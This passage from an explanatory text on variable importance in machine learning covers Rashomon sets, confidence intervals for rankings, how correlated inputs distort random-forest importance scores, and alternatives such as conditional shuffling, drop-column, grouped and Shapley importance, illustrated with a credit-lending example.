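A ranking describes one fitted model, and another model might predict just as well using the variables differently. Suppose an outcome equals half of savings plus half of home equity, which have a correlation of 0.9, plus random noise with a variance of 1. A model that uses both variables has a squared error of 1, and a model that uses only one of them has an error of 1.0475. The importance of savings is 0.5 in the model that uses both, 1.8 in the model that uses only savings, and zero in the model that uses only home equity.

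Breiman named this the Rashomon effect, after the 1950 film in which witnesses describe the same event differently. Fisher and colleagues turned it into a measure called model class reliance. The analyst chooses a class of models (such as all linear models), a reference model and a tolerance. The Rashomon set contains the models in the class whose error exceeds the reference model's by no more than the tolerance. Model class reliance is the range from the lowest to the highest reliance on an input within that set. In the example, a tolerance of 5% admits all three models, so the range for savings runs from 1 to at least 2.7. Every accurate model in the class needs the input if the lowest value is high, and none relies on it much if the highest value is low.

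Fisher and colleagues applied the method to COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to judge the risk of reoffending. They fitted flexible models to predict the scores of 3,373 defendants in Broward County, Florida, with a tolerance of about 10%. Reliance on race and sex together ranged from 1.00 to 1.56, and reliance on age, prior offences and the type of charge from 1.77 to 3.61. Some accurate models therefore made no use of race or sex, and shuffling both never raised the error of an accurate model by more than 56%. Applying the ranges to COMPAS itself requires assuming that the class contains an accurate model with the same reliance as COMPAS, which nobody outside the company can check directly.

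In *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness*, Donnelly, Katta and colleagues (2025) did a similar analysis for lending. They used data on 10,459 people from the credit-scoring company FICO to predict whether each person would repay a line of credit within two years, and examined all the near-optimal small decision trees. The share of a person's credit accounts with a balance appeared important when it was the only input. As they added other inputs, the range of its importance came to include zero, so some accurate trees could do without it. The external risk estimate, a score that banks buy from outside agencies, remained important in every near-optimal tree.

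They then tested how far this conclusion depended on which inputs FICO recorded, since the data lack income, for example. The best tree was 71% accurate. When they widened the set to include trees with 68% accuracy, the range for the external risk estimate reached zero. They concluded that the estimate could easily be replaced by an unrecorded input that would let the bank give applicants more meaningful feedback. Losing three percentage points of accuracy might still be expensive for a bank, so "easily" is open to dispute.

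The range can change with the sample. Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues (2023), in *The Rashomon Importance Distribution*, drew 500 bootstrap resamples from a standard test dataset of 124 observations. The number of near-optimal trees per resample varied from ten to more than ten thousand. For one input, importance ranged from −0.1 to 0.33 in one resample, which suggests that some good models do not rely on it. In another resample, it ranged from 0.33 to 0.36, which suggests that every good model relies on it.

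The Rashomon importance distribution combines variation across resampled datasets with variation across near-optimal models. For each resample, the computer finds all the near-optimal models and calculates the input's importance in each one. It then calculates the share of those models in which the importance is at most k and averages that share over the resamples. Repeating this for every value of k gives a distribution, so an analyst can report the typical importance and the probability that it exceeds zero. In simulations with known answers, intervals built from a single training dataset contained the true importance in 95% of checks on new datasets. Each competing method missed it almost every time for at least one input.

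The method requires a complete list of the near-optimal models, which researchers can compute for small trees and linear models but not for ordinary random forests. Even for small trees, the list can be very large. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) found that importances calculated from the 100 best trees were fairly close to those from the best 10,000, which makes the approach more practical for large lending files.

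### How certain is a rank?

A lender might want to report that savings rank "between second and fourth" rather than "third". *Confident Feature Ranking* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2023) describes how to construct such an interval. The method needs many separate measurements of each input's importance, for example one for each held-out applicant. It compares every pair of inputs with a paired test, since the same applicants supply both measurements, and adjusts for the number of tests. It then counts the significant differences. If one input out of 24 is significantly more important than savings, and 20 are significantly less important, savings rank between second and fourth.

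The adjustment sets a strict threshold. With 24 inputs there are 552 one-sided comparisons, and under Holm's method, one of the two corrections that Neuhof and Benjamini use, the strongest result must have a p-value below about 0.00009 to count at the 5% level. The correction has to cover all the intervals together because people read the ranking first and then focus on the top inputs. Resampling the importances and taking the middle 90% of the resulting ranks is simpler, but in simulations those intervals failed to cover the true ranks. Neuhof and Benjamini's intervals were conservative, covering all the true ranks nearly 100% of the time when the target was 90%.

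Goldwasser and Hooker (2024) object in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* that correcting for every pair loses too much statistical power. They test whether the top input is significantly more important than all the others, then whether the second is significantly more important than those below it, and stop at the first test that fails. The number of tests passed is the number of top places that the data support. If only the first two tests pass, the lender can defend the first two places, but the order from third place down may be due to chance.

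The interval covers only the variation in the measurements used to compute it. Repeated shuffles of the same applicants capture the randomness of shuffling. Measurements for different applicants also capture the variation due to which applicants were sampled. Neither shows whether a newly trained forest would produce the same ranking. To cover that, Neuhof and Benjamini retrained random forests on different samples of 3,000 cases from the COMPAS data and treated each forest's importances as one measurement. With ten forests, the ranks of several inputs remained uncertain. A lender that retrains its forest every year needs this kind of interval to claim that savings generally rank first in its models.

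### What the measure establishes

For the savings tree, a lender could correctly report that shuffling savings among these 100 borrowers raised this model's squared error from 0.15 to 0.17. The statement needs to include the model, the borrowers, the metric and the size of the change. Permutation importance measures how much a fitted model's performance depends on an input in a given population. Shortening the statement to "savings are the most important factor in repayment" leaves out the model and the population.

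## What correlated inputs do to a ranking

When a credit file contains both savings and home equity, and the two have a correlation of 0.9, the importance score of each depends on whether the other is included. Correlation affects a ranking in three ways. In masking, a tree may split on savings and make no use of home equity. In dividing importance, a model may spread its weight over several wealth variables, so that each scores lower than one of them would alone. The third effect is extrapolation. Shuffling one input without the others creates applicants unlike any in the training data, so the forest has to extrapolate to score them, and its errors there count towards the input's importance. Masking and dividing importance lower the scores of correlated inputs, while extrapolation often raises them.

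### Masking

In the earlier example of 100 borrowers, the split at median savings (5 defaults among the 50 high savers, 15 among the 50 low savers) reduces the Gini impurity by 0.02. Suppose a split at median home equity would leave 6 defaults in the upper half and 14 in the lower half, a reduction of 0.013. The tree uses the savings split because it reduces impurity more, so savings receive an importance of 0.02 and home equity receives none, although it would have been nearly as useful.

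Home equity cannot make up the difference further down the tree. If both inputs follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.9 puts about 86 of the 100 borrowers on the same side of both medians. Suppose 43 of the 50 high savers also have high home equity. Of these 43, 4 defaulted, as did 1 of the other 7 high savers. Of the 50 low savers, 43 have low home equity and 13 of these defaulted, as did 2 of the other 7. Splitting both groups by home equity would reduce the impurity by less than 0.001 in total. In a deep tree, home equity would still gain some importance from chance splits near the leaves, but this importance would be unrelated to repayment.

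The number of inputs that the algorithm tries at each split determines how often home equity gets a turn. Suppose the best first split on debt burden would reduce the impurity by 0.010. The average importance that each input earns from the first split is then:

| Inputs tried per split | Savings | Home equity | Debt burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.007 | 0.004 | 0.003 |
| 2 | 0.013 | 0.004 | 0 |
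| 3 | 0.020 | 0 | 0 |

When all three inputs are available, every tree splits on savings first. When only two are available, one tree in three has to choose between home equity and debt burden, and it chooses home equity. On the same data, savings can have three times the importance of home equity, or home equity can have none, depending on a software setting that modellers usually choose for accuracy. Resampling reduces this contrast, because home equity ranks ahead of debt burden by a single defaulter and some bootstrap samples will reverse that order.

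Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Variable Importance Scored by Random Forests*, found inputs with importance near zero in several public datasets. One dataset describes wheat kernels by seven measurements, including area, perimeter and compactness, which is calculated from area and perimeter. Compactness scored almost nothing in a standard forest, even though compactness alone helps to distinguish the types of wheat. In data on 303 heart patients, age also scored close to zero. Age correlates with the patient's maximum heart rate and the number of major vessels visible in a scan, and its score rose substantially when Zhou and colleagues removed the inputs correlated with it before measuring.

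They call the original score for age unreasonable because age plays a large part in heart disease, but a forest that already has the scan results may predict just as well without age. In that case, a score near zero correctly describes what the model relies on. A low score does not mean that age is unrelated to heart disease, or that home equity is unrelated to repayment.

### Dividing importance

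Permutation importance also falls when a model uses all of the correlated inputs. Suppose a model contains p wealth variables, each with a variance of 1. Every pair has the same correlation c, and every variable has the same covariance t with the outcome. For normally distributed data, Gregorutti and colleagues proved that each variable's permutation importance is

I = 2 · (t / (1 + (p − 1)c))²

The formula follows from the result that, in a linear model, the importance of an input with variance 1 is twice its squared coefficient. By symmetry, the best model gives every wealth variable the same coefficient, α. Savings contribute α to the covariance between savings and the outcome, and each of the other p − 1 wealth variables contributes αc. The total is t, so α = t / (1 + (p − 1)c).

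The table uses t = 0.7, c = 0.9 and an outcome with variance 1. The impurity-based scores are for an idealised forest that divides its wealth splits equally and stops before it fits noise, so the scores add up to the variance that wealth explains.

| Wealth variables in the model | Permutation importance of each | Impurity-based importance of each | Outcome variance explained by wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
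| 1 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 49% |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 52% |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 53% |
| 4 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 53% |

If the model also includes a debt variable that is independent of wealth and has a covariance of 0.4 with the outcome, that variable's permutation importance is 0.32 however many wealth variables the model contains. When savings is the only wealth variable, it ranks well above debt. Once the modeller adds home equity, both wealth variables rank below debt, even though the model predicts slightly better from wealth than before and wealth still explains three times as much of the outcome as debt does. The impurity-based ranking changes more slowly. Debt scores 0.16 on that measure, which is lower than the score of each wealth variable until the modeller adds a fourth.

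Permutation importance falls faster because it depends on the square of the coefficient. If two inputs are nearly identical, each carries about half the weight, and shuffling one raises the error about a quarter as much as if it carried all the weight. The two scores then add up to about half of what one input would have scored alone, so summing the permutation scores of the wealth variables understates the importance of wealth.

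In this example with two wealth variables, a correlation above 0.75 between them is enough to move debt into first place.

Gregorutti and colleagues proved the formula for the ideal model, but nobody had proved that the importance scores of actual forests converge to it when inputs are correlated. They therefore tested it on forests of 1,000 trees, with t = 0.7 and correlations from 0 to 1. The average scores over 100 simulations followed the formula, both in these tests and when they fixed the correlation at 0.5 and increased the number of correlated inputs from 2 to 62.

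In another simulation by Gregorutti and colleagues, two inputs each had an association of 0.7 with the outcome and a correlation of 0.9 with each other. Four independent inputs had a weaker association with the outcome, 0.6, but all four ranked above the two stronger inputs. The researchers then repeatedly removed the lowest-ranked input and refitted the forest. After one of the two strong inputs was removed, the other rose to first place. A modeller who had kept only the top four inputs from the original ranking would have discarded both strong inputs.

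Real wealth variables are unlikely to have exactly equal covariances with repayment, and small differences can change their importances a great deal. Suppose savings have a covariance of 0.70 with the outcome and home equity 0.65, with the same correlation of 0.9. The best linear model gives them coefficients of 0.61 and 0.11, so their importances are 0.73 and 0.02. If the two covariances were swapped in a new sample of borrowers, the importances would swap too. A forest usually shares importance more evenly, because each split considers only a few randomly drawn inputs, which often include home equity but not savings. Even so, the order of two near-copies is a poor guide to which one matters more.

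Some correlations raise permutation importance instead. People with higher incomes tend to take out larger loans, and higher income makes repayment more likely while a larger loan makes it less likely. If we reverse the sign of loan size so that higher values are safer, its correlation with income becomes negative, say −0.5. If each input has a covariance of 0.4 with repayment, the formula gives each an importance of 1.28, compared with 0.32 if they were uncorrelated. Each input partly hides the other's effect, so the model relies heavily on both, and shuffling either one greatly increases its error.

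### Extrapolation

Shuffling savings breaks their link with every other input as well as with repayment. If the file also records total assets, shuffling can produce an applicant with $200,000 in savings and $5,000 in total assets, which is impossible. It can also produce combinations that are possible but very rare. If savings and home equity have a correlation of 0.9, fewer than one applicant in a thousand has values for the two that differ by more than 1.5 standard deviations, but after shuffling 29% do.

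A forest still has to score these applicants. In *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*, Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2019) studied a simple case where the outcome depended on only one input, and a second, irrelevant input had a correlation of 0.9 with the first. They trained forests on 200 observations and repeated this 100 times. The predictions correctly changed with only the relevant input where there were data, but they changed with both inputs away from the data.

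Suppose repayment depends only on savings, and an applicant has little savings and little home equity. Shuffling the home equity values gives her a large amount of it. No borrower in the training data looks like her, so each tree puts her in a leaf with borrowers who resemble her in only one respect. Trees that split on savings group her with poor households, and trees that split on home equity group her with rich ones. The forest averages the two and gives her a better score, although her chance of repaying hasn't changed. This increases the error, so home equity receives importance even though it has no effect on repayment.

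Hooker and colleagues also ran a larger test in which they knew the correct ranking. The outcome was a weighted sum of ten inputs, each spread evenly between 0 and 1, plus a little noise. Five inputs had a coefficient of 1, and the others had 0, 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. In each of 50 simulations, they drew 2,000 observations and fitted a random forest, a neural network and a linear regression. When all the inputs were independent, the three models ranked them correctly. When the first two inputs had a correlation of 0.9, the linear regression still ranked them correctly, but the forest and the neural network ranked those two above the three other inputs with a coefficient of 1, and frequently above the input with a coefficient of 1.2.

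In a second version, the two correlated inputs had a coefficient of 0.8, which should have put them at an average of fourth from the bottom. When the correlation was weak, the error disappeared as the sample grew. When it was strong, the average position improved but never got below fifth from the bottom, even with 5,000 observations. The out-of-bag measure, the default in the R software, was especially prone to the error in small samples.

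Extrapolation explains why an irrelevant input gains importance, but Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that it does not fully explain why two equally relevant inputs both gain. They suggest that the trees also split on one or the other more often because two inputs that rise and fall together produce a larger combined signal than two independent inputs would.

Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, repeated the ten-input test with 2,000 observations and 50 replications. They also calculated what the scores would be if each replacement value had to be plausible given the applicant's other inputs. Under that restriction, the importance of each of the two correlated inputs would fall from 0.167 to 0.033 as their correlation rises from 0 to 0.9, because most of the information in one is also in the other. Ordinary shuffling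 left the scores near 0.167 in the linear regression and the neural network, and raised them in the forest.

The neural network result differs from that of Hooker and colleagues. One possible reason is that the network in the newer study explained 99% of the variance in new data, whereas the forest explained 85%. A model that has learned the true formula also predicts accurately for unusual applicants.

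Shuffling correlated inputs can distort importance scores more in other models than in forests. Borgonovo and colleagues also used a dataset of 506 housing records from Boston, where the variance of house values is about 84. In a regression that included interactions between inputs, shuffling one input, ZN, gave it an importance of about 220. Restricting the shuffle to plausible values reduced that to 0.72. The forest's scores changed much less. A forest predicts by averaging outcomes from its training data, so even for an implausible house, its prediction stays between the lowest and highest prices in that data. For the same reason, a credit forest's predicted default probability stays between 0 and 1, which limits how much error a shuffled applicant can add.

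In a real example, Hooker and Mentch used random forests to predict hourly bicycle rentals from 14 inputs. Temperature ranked high when they shuffled its values and kept the fitted forest, but low when they trained a new forest with the values shuffled and measured the loss of accuracy. Extrapolation may explain part of the gap. Redundancy could also explain some of it, since a new forest can learn to get the same information from other inputs.

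### Why some studies find inflated scores and others find shrunken ones

Zhou and colleagues say that correlated inputs tend to get scores that are too low. In 2008, Strobl and colleagues described the scores of correlated inputs as "highly overestimated". Both are right about their own experiments, because they compare the scores with different things.

When two inputs are equally useful, the covariance of each with the outcome is t = α(1 + c), where α is each input's coefficient and c is the correlation between them. Gregorutti and colleagues hold t fixed and raise c, so α falls, and importance falls with it. Hooker and colleagues hold α fixed at 1, so t rises with c and nearly doubles in their test. An ideal model would give the correlated inputs the same importance as before the correlation rose, so any increase in the forest's scores counts as inflation.

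Strobl and colleagues also fixed the coefficients. Their outcome was a weighted sum of twelve inputs. Four of the inputs had correlations of 0.9 with each other and coefficients of 5, 5, 2 and 0. Four independent inputs had coefficients of −5, −5, −2 and 0, so each correlated input had an independent counterpart of the same strength. The last four inputs had no effect. Over 500 simulations, the correlated inputs scored much higher than their counterparts, and the gap was largest when the algorithm tried few inputs per split.

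Nicodemus, Malley and colleagues (2010) used the same design in *The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation*, with 2,000 observations per simulation and 5,000 trees per forest. Their figures show that the advantage comes from correlation with inputs that affect the outcome. The fourth correlated input has a coefficient of 0, but because it moves with three such inputs, it gets a coefficient of 0.9 × (5 + 5 + 2) = 10.8 when used alone in a regression. Its correlation with the outcome is about 0.79, compared with only −0.36 for the independent inputs with coefficients of −5.

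At the top of a tree, the algorithm compares inputs one at a time, so the useless input looks much better than two influential ones. In the simulations by Strobl and colleagues, trees chose it for the first split more often than either of them, as long as the algorithm had several inputs to choose from. Lower down, the tree has usually already split on one of the influential correlated inputs, so most of the useless input's advantage disappears.

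Nicodemus and colleagues conclude that a forest's permutation importance falls between the results of looking at inputs one at a time and those of a regression that includes them all. With one input tried per split, the scores were closer to the one-at-a-time results. With eight, the useless input's score fell relative to those of the influential inputs. When none of the inputs had any effect on the outcome, the correlated inputs scored only about 0.014 higher than the others. Correlation therefore transfers importance from inputs that have an effect to inputs that move with them, rather than creating importance on its own.

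Converting the scores to z-scores reversed part of the ranking. The two strong independent inputs moved to the top because the trees split on them more often, which made their standard errors smaller. The z-scores also favoured correlated inputs when no input had an effect.

Which effect dominates depends on what is being compared. Adding home equity to a model that already contains savings will usually lower the score of savings, because the two inputs divide the importance while the borrowers, their repayment records and therefore t stay the same. Inflation is the bigger danger when someone compares inputs within one forest and treats the ranking as a list of separate effects, especially with a small file, a very high correlation or few inputs tried per split. Both effects can occur in the same forest. If repayment depended on savings alone, savings would score lower than in a forest without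 home equity, and home equity would score above zero.

Statisticians disagree about whether to call the inflated scores an error. A letter to the editor, *On the term ‘interaction’ and related phrases in the literature*, describes a high score for an input with no effect of its own as "not outright wrong", because there is more than one concept of importance, though people used to regression coefficients would not expect it. Nicodemus and colleagues think an inflated score for a marker can even be useful in genetics, because it can point researchers to the right stretch of DNA. A lender who only wants to know which kinds of information to collect could make the same argument for wealth variables. Someone who wants to know whether home equity matters once savings are known needs a different measure, such as conditional permutation importance, which *Conditional permutation importance revisited*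 (Debeer and Strobl, 2020) describes as "more partial".

### Published claims that forests handle correlated inputs

Random forests largely handle multicollinearity, meaning strong correlations among the inputs, in their predictions but not in their importance rankings. The predictions barely change with the choice between near-copies of an input. Applied papers sometimes say that forests take care of multicollinearity without limiting the claim to predictions.

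*A Global Analysis of Within-Country Health Inequalities* (Bendavid, Littleton and colleagues, 2025) fitted a forest to 191 indicators for 181 countries to find the factors most closely associated with unequal lifespans. The researchers write that forests "can manage multicollinearity among variables" and can identify importance robustly even when factors are correlated. Infant mortality received 65% of the total importance and life expectancy 32%, leaving about 3% for the other 189 indicators.

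Their own follow-up analysis contradicts the claim. When they removed infant mortality and life expectancy and reran the forest, the top three indicators were maternal mortality, deaths before the age of five and the crude death rate. Deaths before the age of five include infant deaths, so that indicator overlaps with one of the two they had removed. Anyone who had seen only the first ranking would have concluded that maternal mortality was almost irrelevant. The paper still describes infant mortality and life expectancy as the "principal drivers" of health inequality.

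Before fitting the forest, Bendavid and colleagues dropped one indicator from nearly every pair with a correlation above 0.85. That threshold is too high to stop correlated inputs from splitting importance between them. By Gregorutti and colleagues' formula, two equally useful inputs with a correlation of 0.85 each keep only 29% of the permutation importance that one would have alone.

In the other example, *Credit Spread Approximation and Improvement using Random Forest Regression*, Mercadier and Lardy (2021) used a forest to estimate the price of insurance against a company's default, with 47,476 weekly observations of 308 companies. Their main input was E2C, their own formula combining a company's debt with the volatility of its share price. They also included the company's credit rating, size, industry and location. They say there is no need to remove multicollinearity before fitting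 a forest, and that permutation importance is "useful to distinguish the importance among correlated variables".

The simulations by Strobl and colleagues and by Nicodemus and colleagues directly contradict that second statement. In both, an input with a coefficient of zero scored above independent inputs that also had no effect, only because it was correlated with other inputs.

E2C ranked far ahead of the other inputs, and Mercadier and Lardy conclude that it is the predominant predictor. In a footnote, they report replacing it with CreditGrades, an older formula whose results have a correlation of about 0.9 with E2C's. The forest was just as accurate, and CreditGrades became the top input, though by a smaller margin. So the forest needed a formula of this type, but not E2C in particular. If they had included both, and the two were equally useful, the dividing formula suggests that each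 would have kept about 28% of its importance. Company size or credit rating might then have ranked first, even though the companies and the price of insuring them were the same.

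## Conditional, drop-column, grouped and Shapley importance

Statisticians have proposed several alternatives to ordinary shuffling for correlated inputs. They rank the same inputs differently, mainly because they measure different things. In the previous section's example, two wealth variables have a correlation of 0.9, and debt burden is independent of both. The best linear model gives each wealth variable a coefficient of 0.368 and debt burden a coefficient of 0.4.

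| Method | Question it answers | Savings | Home equity | Debt burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary shuffling | How much does the error rise if applicants get a random applicant's value? | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| Conditional shuffling | How much does it rise if the new value fits the applicant's other inputs? | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.32 |
| Drop-column | How much worse is a model built without the input? | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.16 |
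| Shapley shares | How much does the input add on average, over all orders of adding inputs? | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| Block shuffling | How much does the error rise if savings and home equity move together? | 1.03 for both | (same block) | 0.32 |

Shuffling scores are on a larger scale than the others, so only ratios can be compared across rows. Debt burden is about six times as important as savings by conditional shuffling or drop-column importance, but only 0.6 times as important by Shapley shares. Grouped together, the wealth features are three times as important as debt burden.

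### Shuffling among similar applicants

Conditional shuffling replaces an applicant's savings with a value that is plausible given her other inputs, for example by shuffling savings only among similar applicants. In 2008, Strobl and colleagues proposed a version that groups applicants by the cut points each tree already uses on the inputs correlated with savings.

The importance of savings depends on how wide the groups are. Suppose the software only separates applicants above the median home equity from those below it, and both inputs follow a bell curve. Savings then still rise with home equity within each half, and the importance of savings falls from 0.27 to 0.13. It reaches 0.05 only when the groups are very narrow.

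*A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion, 2025) describes a method that needs no groups. The analyst fits a second model that predicts savings from the other inputs, and records each applicant's residual, which is her actual savings minus her predicted savings. The analyst then shuffles the residuals, adds them back to the predictions and runs the new savings figures through the original credit model.

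In the example, predicted savings are 0.9 times home equity. An applicant at +1.0 on home equity and +1.2 on savings has predicted savings of 0.9 and a residual of 0.3. If she receives another applicant's residual of −0.5, her savings become 0.4, whereas ordinary shuffling could have given her −2.

Home equity explains 81% of the variance in savings, leaving 19% unexplained. The importance of savings is therefore 2 × 0.368² × 0.19, or about 0.05. The other inputs do not help predict debt burden, so its importance stays at 2 × 0.4², or 0.32.

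The method needs one extra model per input but never refits the credit model. The extra models can be wrong, however. Shuffling residuals assumes that they are equally spread out for everyone, but savings probably vary more among rich households than among poor ones. A large residual from a rich household could give a poor applicant a negative balance. Reyero Lobo and colleagues describe a partial safeguard. In large samples, an input that adds no information scores about zero if either the credit model or the model of that input is accurate.

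### Retraining without the input

To measure drop-column importance, the analyst deletes the savings column, trains a new forest and compares its error on new applicants with the original forest's. Statisticians often call this LOCO, for "leave one covariate out".

In the example, the full model explains 0.676 of the outcome's variance, with 0.516 coming from the two wealth variables and 0.16 from debt burden. Removing savings lowers the explained variance by 0.026, because home equity alone still explains 0.49. Removing debt burden lowers it by 0.16.

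Both losses are exactly half the conditional shuffling scores. Reyero Lobo and colleagues proved that this always holds for squared error and an ideal model. A retrained model replaces the missing savings figure with the best guess from the other inputs, which is wrong by the residual. Conditional shuffling adds another applicant's residual to that guess, which doubles the loss.

Retraining without a feature and conditionally shuffling it can give different results when the model is not ideal. Christoph Molnar, who wrote a textbook on interpretable machine learning, argues that the two methods are not directly comparable, because retraining measures how the learning algorithm responds to losing a feature, while conditional shuffling examines one fitted model. Reyero Lobo and colleagues reply that both estimate the same property of the population. Molnar's distinction matters to a lender.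 Suppose its model relies only on savings to measure wealth, with a coefficient of 0.7. Conditionally shuffling savings raises the error by 0.10, because this model cannot switch to home equity. If the lender retrains without savings, the new model uses home equity and predicts just as well. Conditional shuffling therefore better shows what the current model relies on, while retraining better shows whether the lender needs to collect savings data at all.

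Retraining takes a lot of computation, since a file with 24 inputs needs 24 more forests. The result is also noisy, because the loss of 0.026 has to be distinguished from random differences between two forests. Hooker and Mentch prefer to shuffle the column before retraining instead of deleting it, which keeps the number of inputs the same and makes the two forests easier to compare.

Forests can also underestimate the loss. Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, simulated an outcome that depended on 21 correlated inputs and used retrained forests to estimate the importance of one of them. The estimates were too low, and the bias grew with the correlation. Verdinelli and Wasserman reduced the bias by fitting a linear regression and then training the forest on its residuals.

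Near-copies are a more basic problem. If a lender recorded the same savings balance in two columns, each would have a drop-column importance of zero, however useful the balance was. Verdinelli and Wasserman recommend dividing the loss by the share of the input's variance that the other inputs cannot predict. This gives 0.026/0.19, or 0.14, for savings and 0.16 for debt burden. Each is half of that input's ordinary shuffling score. For exact copies, the result is zero divided by zero, and Verdinelli and Wasserman think it makes sense to say that importance cannot be estimated.

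### Sobol-MDA: removing an input without retraining

In *MDA for random forests*, Bénard, Da Veiga and Scornet (2021) found a way to estimate the drop-column loss from a single forest. MDA, or "mean decrease accuracy", is another name for permutation importance. A total Sobol index is the drop-column loss as a share of the outcome's variance.

Bénard and colleagues first worked out that, in a large sample, the ordinary shuffling score is the sum of the drop-column loss, the variance the input would contribute if it were independent of the others, and a term that grows as the inputs become more dependent. For savings these are 0.026, 0.136 and 0.110, which add up to 0.27. For debt burden they are 0.16, 0.16 and zero. They say the last term has no clear interpretation, and their correction keeps only the drop-column loss.

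The algorithm ignores the splits on one input. The earlier tree splits 1,000 borrowers by savings and then splits the low savers by debt burden. To remove savings, the computer sends everyone down both branches of the savings split. Every borrower with heavy debts then lands in the same two leaves, the one for low savers with heavy debts and the one for high savers, so their new prediction is the repayment rate of all borrowers with heavy debts. If 110 of the 200 low savers with heavy debts repaid, and 255 of the 300 high savers with heavy debts did, the prediction is 365/500, or 73%, whatever the applicant's savings. The computer does this for every tree and measures the rise in out-of-bag error.

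The Sobol-MDA's computing time does not depend on the number of inputs, whereas retraining time grows with the square of that number. In one simulation, 200 inputs formed five groups of 40, with a correlation of 0.8 inside each group, and only one input per group affected the outcome. With 1,000 observations, the Sobol-MDA ranked the five relevant inputs as the top five 90% of the time. Breiman's permutation measure never did, and a version based on the whole forest's error did so 33% of the time. A retraining method that splits the data several times also never succeeded, which Bénard and colleagues attribute to noise from the splitting.

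The supporting proof covers only small trees. It requires the number of leaves per tree to grow more slowly than the logarithm of the sample size, which suggests fewer than about 20 leaves for a million borrowers. Trees in lenders' forests usually have far more. Like drop-column importance, the Sobol-MDA also gives low scores to variables that are near-copies of each other, so savings and home equity would both score about 0.03.

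### Shuffling a block of inputs

A lender who wants to know how much wealth matters can shuffle savings and home equity together. Each applicant receives both figures from one other person, so the pair stays realistic. Together they contribute 0.368 × (savings + home equity) to the prediction. The variance of their sum is 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.9, or 3.8, so the variance of the contribution is 0.368² × 3.8, or 0.516. Shuffling the pair increases the error by twice that, 1.03, compared with 0.32 for debt burden.

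Adding up the separate scores would give only 0.54. Hooker and Mentch point out that no measure of single inputs can recover the joint importance, and they recommend removing or shuffling correlated inputs together and then retraining. Zhou and colleagues remove the columns because they found that forests trained with three or more shuffled columns were less accurate than forests trained without them. At some splits, the trees with shuffled columns had only noise to choose from.

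One weakness of grouping is that adding inputs to a group never makes it look less important, because removing more information can't make an ideal model better. Verdinelli and Wasserman suggest starting with one input, adding the others in order of their correlation with it, and plotting the group's importance at each step.

The other weakness is that the ranking depends on how someone chooses the groups. Suppose the lender groups home equity and debt burden as "mortgage position" and leaves savings on its own. Shuffling that group gives it an importance of 2 × (0.136 + 0.16), or 0.59, against 0.27 for savings. The mortgage group now ranks first, although the model and applicants haven't changed.

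Software can choose the groups from the data, but different algorithms choose different groups. Zhou and colleagues measure an input's importance by removing it and everything correlated with it, then adding only that input back. On this measure, savings would score 0.49, the variance they explain without home equity. In the wheat kernel data, the importance of groove length rose sharply when each measurement had its own list of correlated measurements, but didn't change when a clustering algorithm divided the measurements into separate groups. The algorithm had grouped groove length with kernel length and put area and perimeter in another group, where they could still mask it.

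### Choosing what to hold fixed

*Relative Feature Importance* (König, Molnar and colleagues, 2020) generalizes ordinary and conditional shuffling by letting the analyst choose a set of variables, G, to condition on. The input's values are replaced with draws from its distribution given G, and its importance is the resulting rise in error. Ordinary shuffling is the case where G is empty, and conditional shuffling is the case where G contains all the other inputs.

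In the example, the importance of savings relative to debt burden is still 0.27, because someone's debts don't help predict their savings. Relative to home equity, it falls to 0.05. An analyst can therefore identify the input responsible for the drop.

G can also include variables that the model never used, such as a protected characteristic that cannot legally be used in the score. Suppose such a characteristic accounts for 9% of the variance in savings and doesn't improve predictions of repayment once the inputs are known. The importance of savings relative to this characteristic would be 0.25 instead of 0.27.

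König and colleagues tested this on a simulated outcome with a hidden common cause. They trained a linear regression on three inputs, leaving out that cause, and then computed each input's importance relative to it. Importance stayed the same for the input unrelated to the cause. It fell but stayed above zero for the input that was linked to the cause and also had its own effect on the outcome. It fell to zero for the input associated with the outcome only through the cause. Neither ordinary nor conditional shuffling can generally distinguish these cases.

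The analyst still has to estimate the distribution of each input given G, which is hard with many continuous variables. A small G also produces unrealistic applicants, as ordinary shuffling does. König and colleagues warn that a score of zero may only mean that the model fits poorly.

### Shapley shares of explained variance

Shapley shares divide the variance a model explains among its inputs. Lloyd Shapley devised the formula in 1953 to divide a payout among the players of a cooperative game. The best-known version for whole models is SAGE, which Covert, Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2020.

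Let v(S) be the variance explained by a model that uses only the inputs in a set S, and let p be the number of inputs. The share of input X is

φ(X) = Σ(sets S without X) [|S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p!] · [v(S with X) − v(S)]

The fraction in front is the probability that, in a random order of all the inputs, exactly those in S come before X. For savings, there are four possible sets:

| Inputs already in the model | Weight | Variance that savings add |
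|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 0.49 |
| Debt burden | 1/6 | 0.49 |
| Home equity | 1/6 | 0.026 |
| Home equity and debt burden | 1/3 | 0.026 |

The weighted average is 0.26. Home equity gets the same, and debt burden gets 0.16, because it adds 0.16 in every order. The three shares add up to 0.676, the variance the full model explains.

Each term in the sum is a drop-column loss in a smaller model. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) describes the Shapley value as a weighted average of those losses over all the submodels. With 24 inputs, there are more than eight million sets of the other inputs to consider for each input, so analysts sample the sets at random. Verdinelli and Wasserman note that the number of sampled sets must grow in proportion to the number of observations, which can require refitting the model thousands of times.

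A faster approach keeps one model and averages its predictions over possible values of the missing inputs. These values should fit the known inputs, but *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (2026) reports that sampling them exactly is intractable and that software typically shuffles the values instead. This changes what the shares mean. Suppose the outcome depended only on savings and debt burden, with coefficients of 0.7 and 0.4. Home equity would explain 0.40 on its own, because it is correlated with savings, and nothing once savings were known. With realistic values, its Shapley share would be 0.20, the average of 0.40 and zero, which is higher than debt burden's share. With shuffled values, its share would be zero, because the model doesn't use it.

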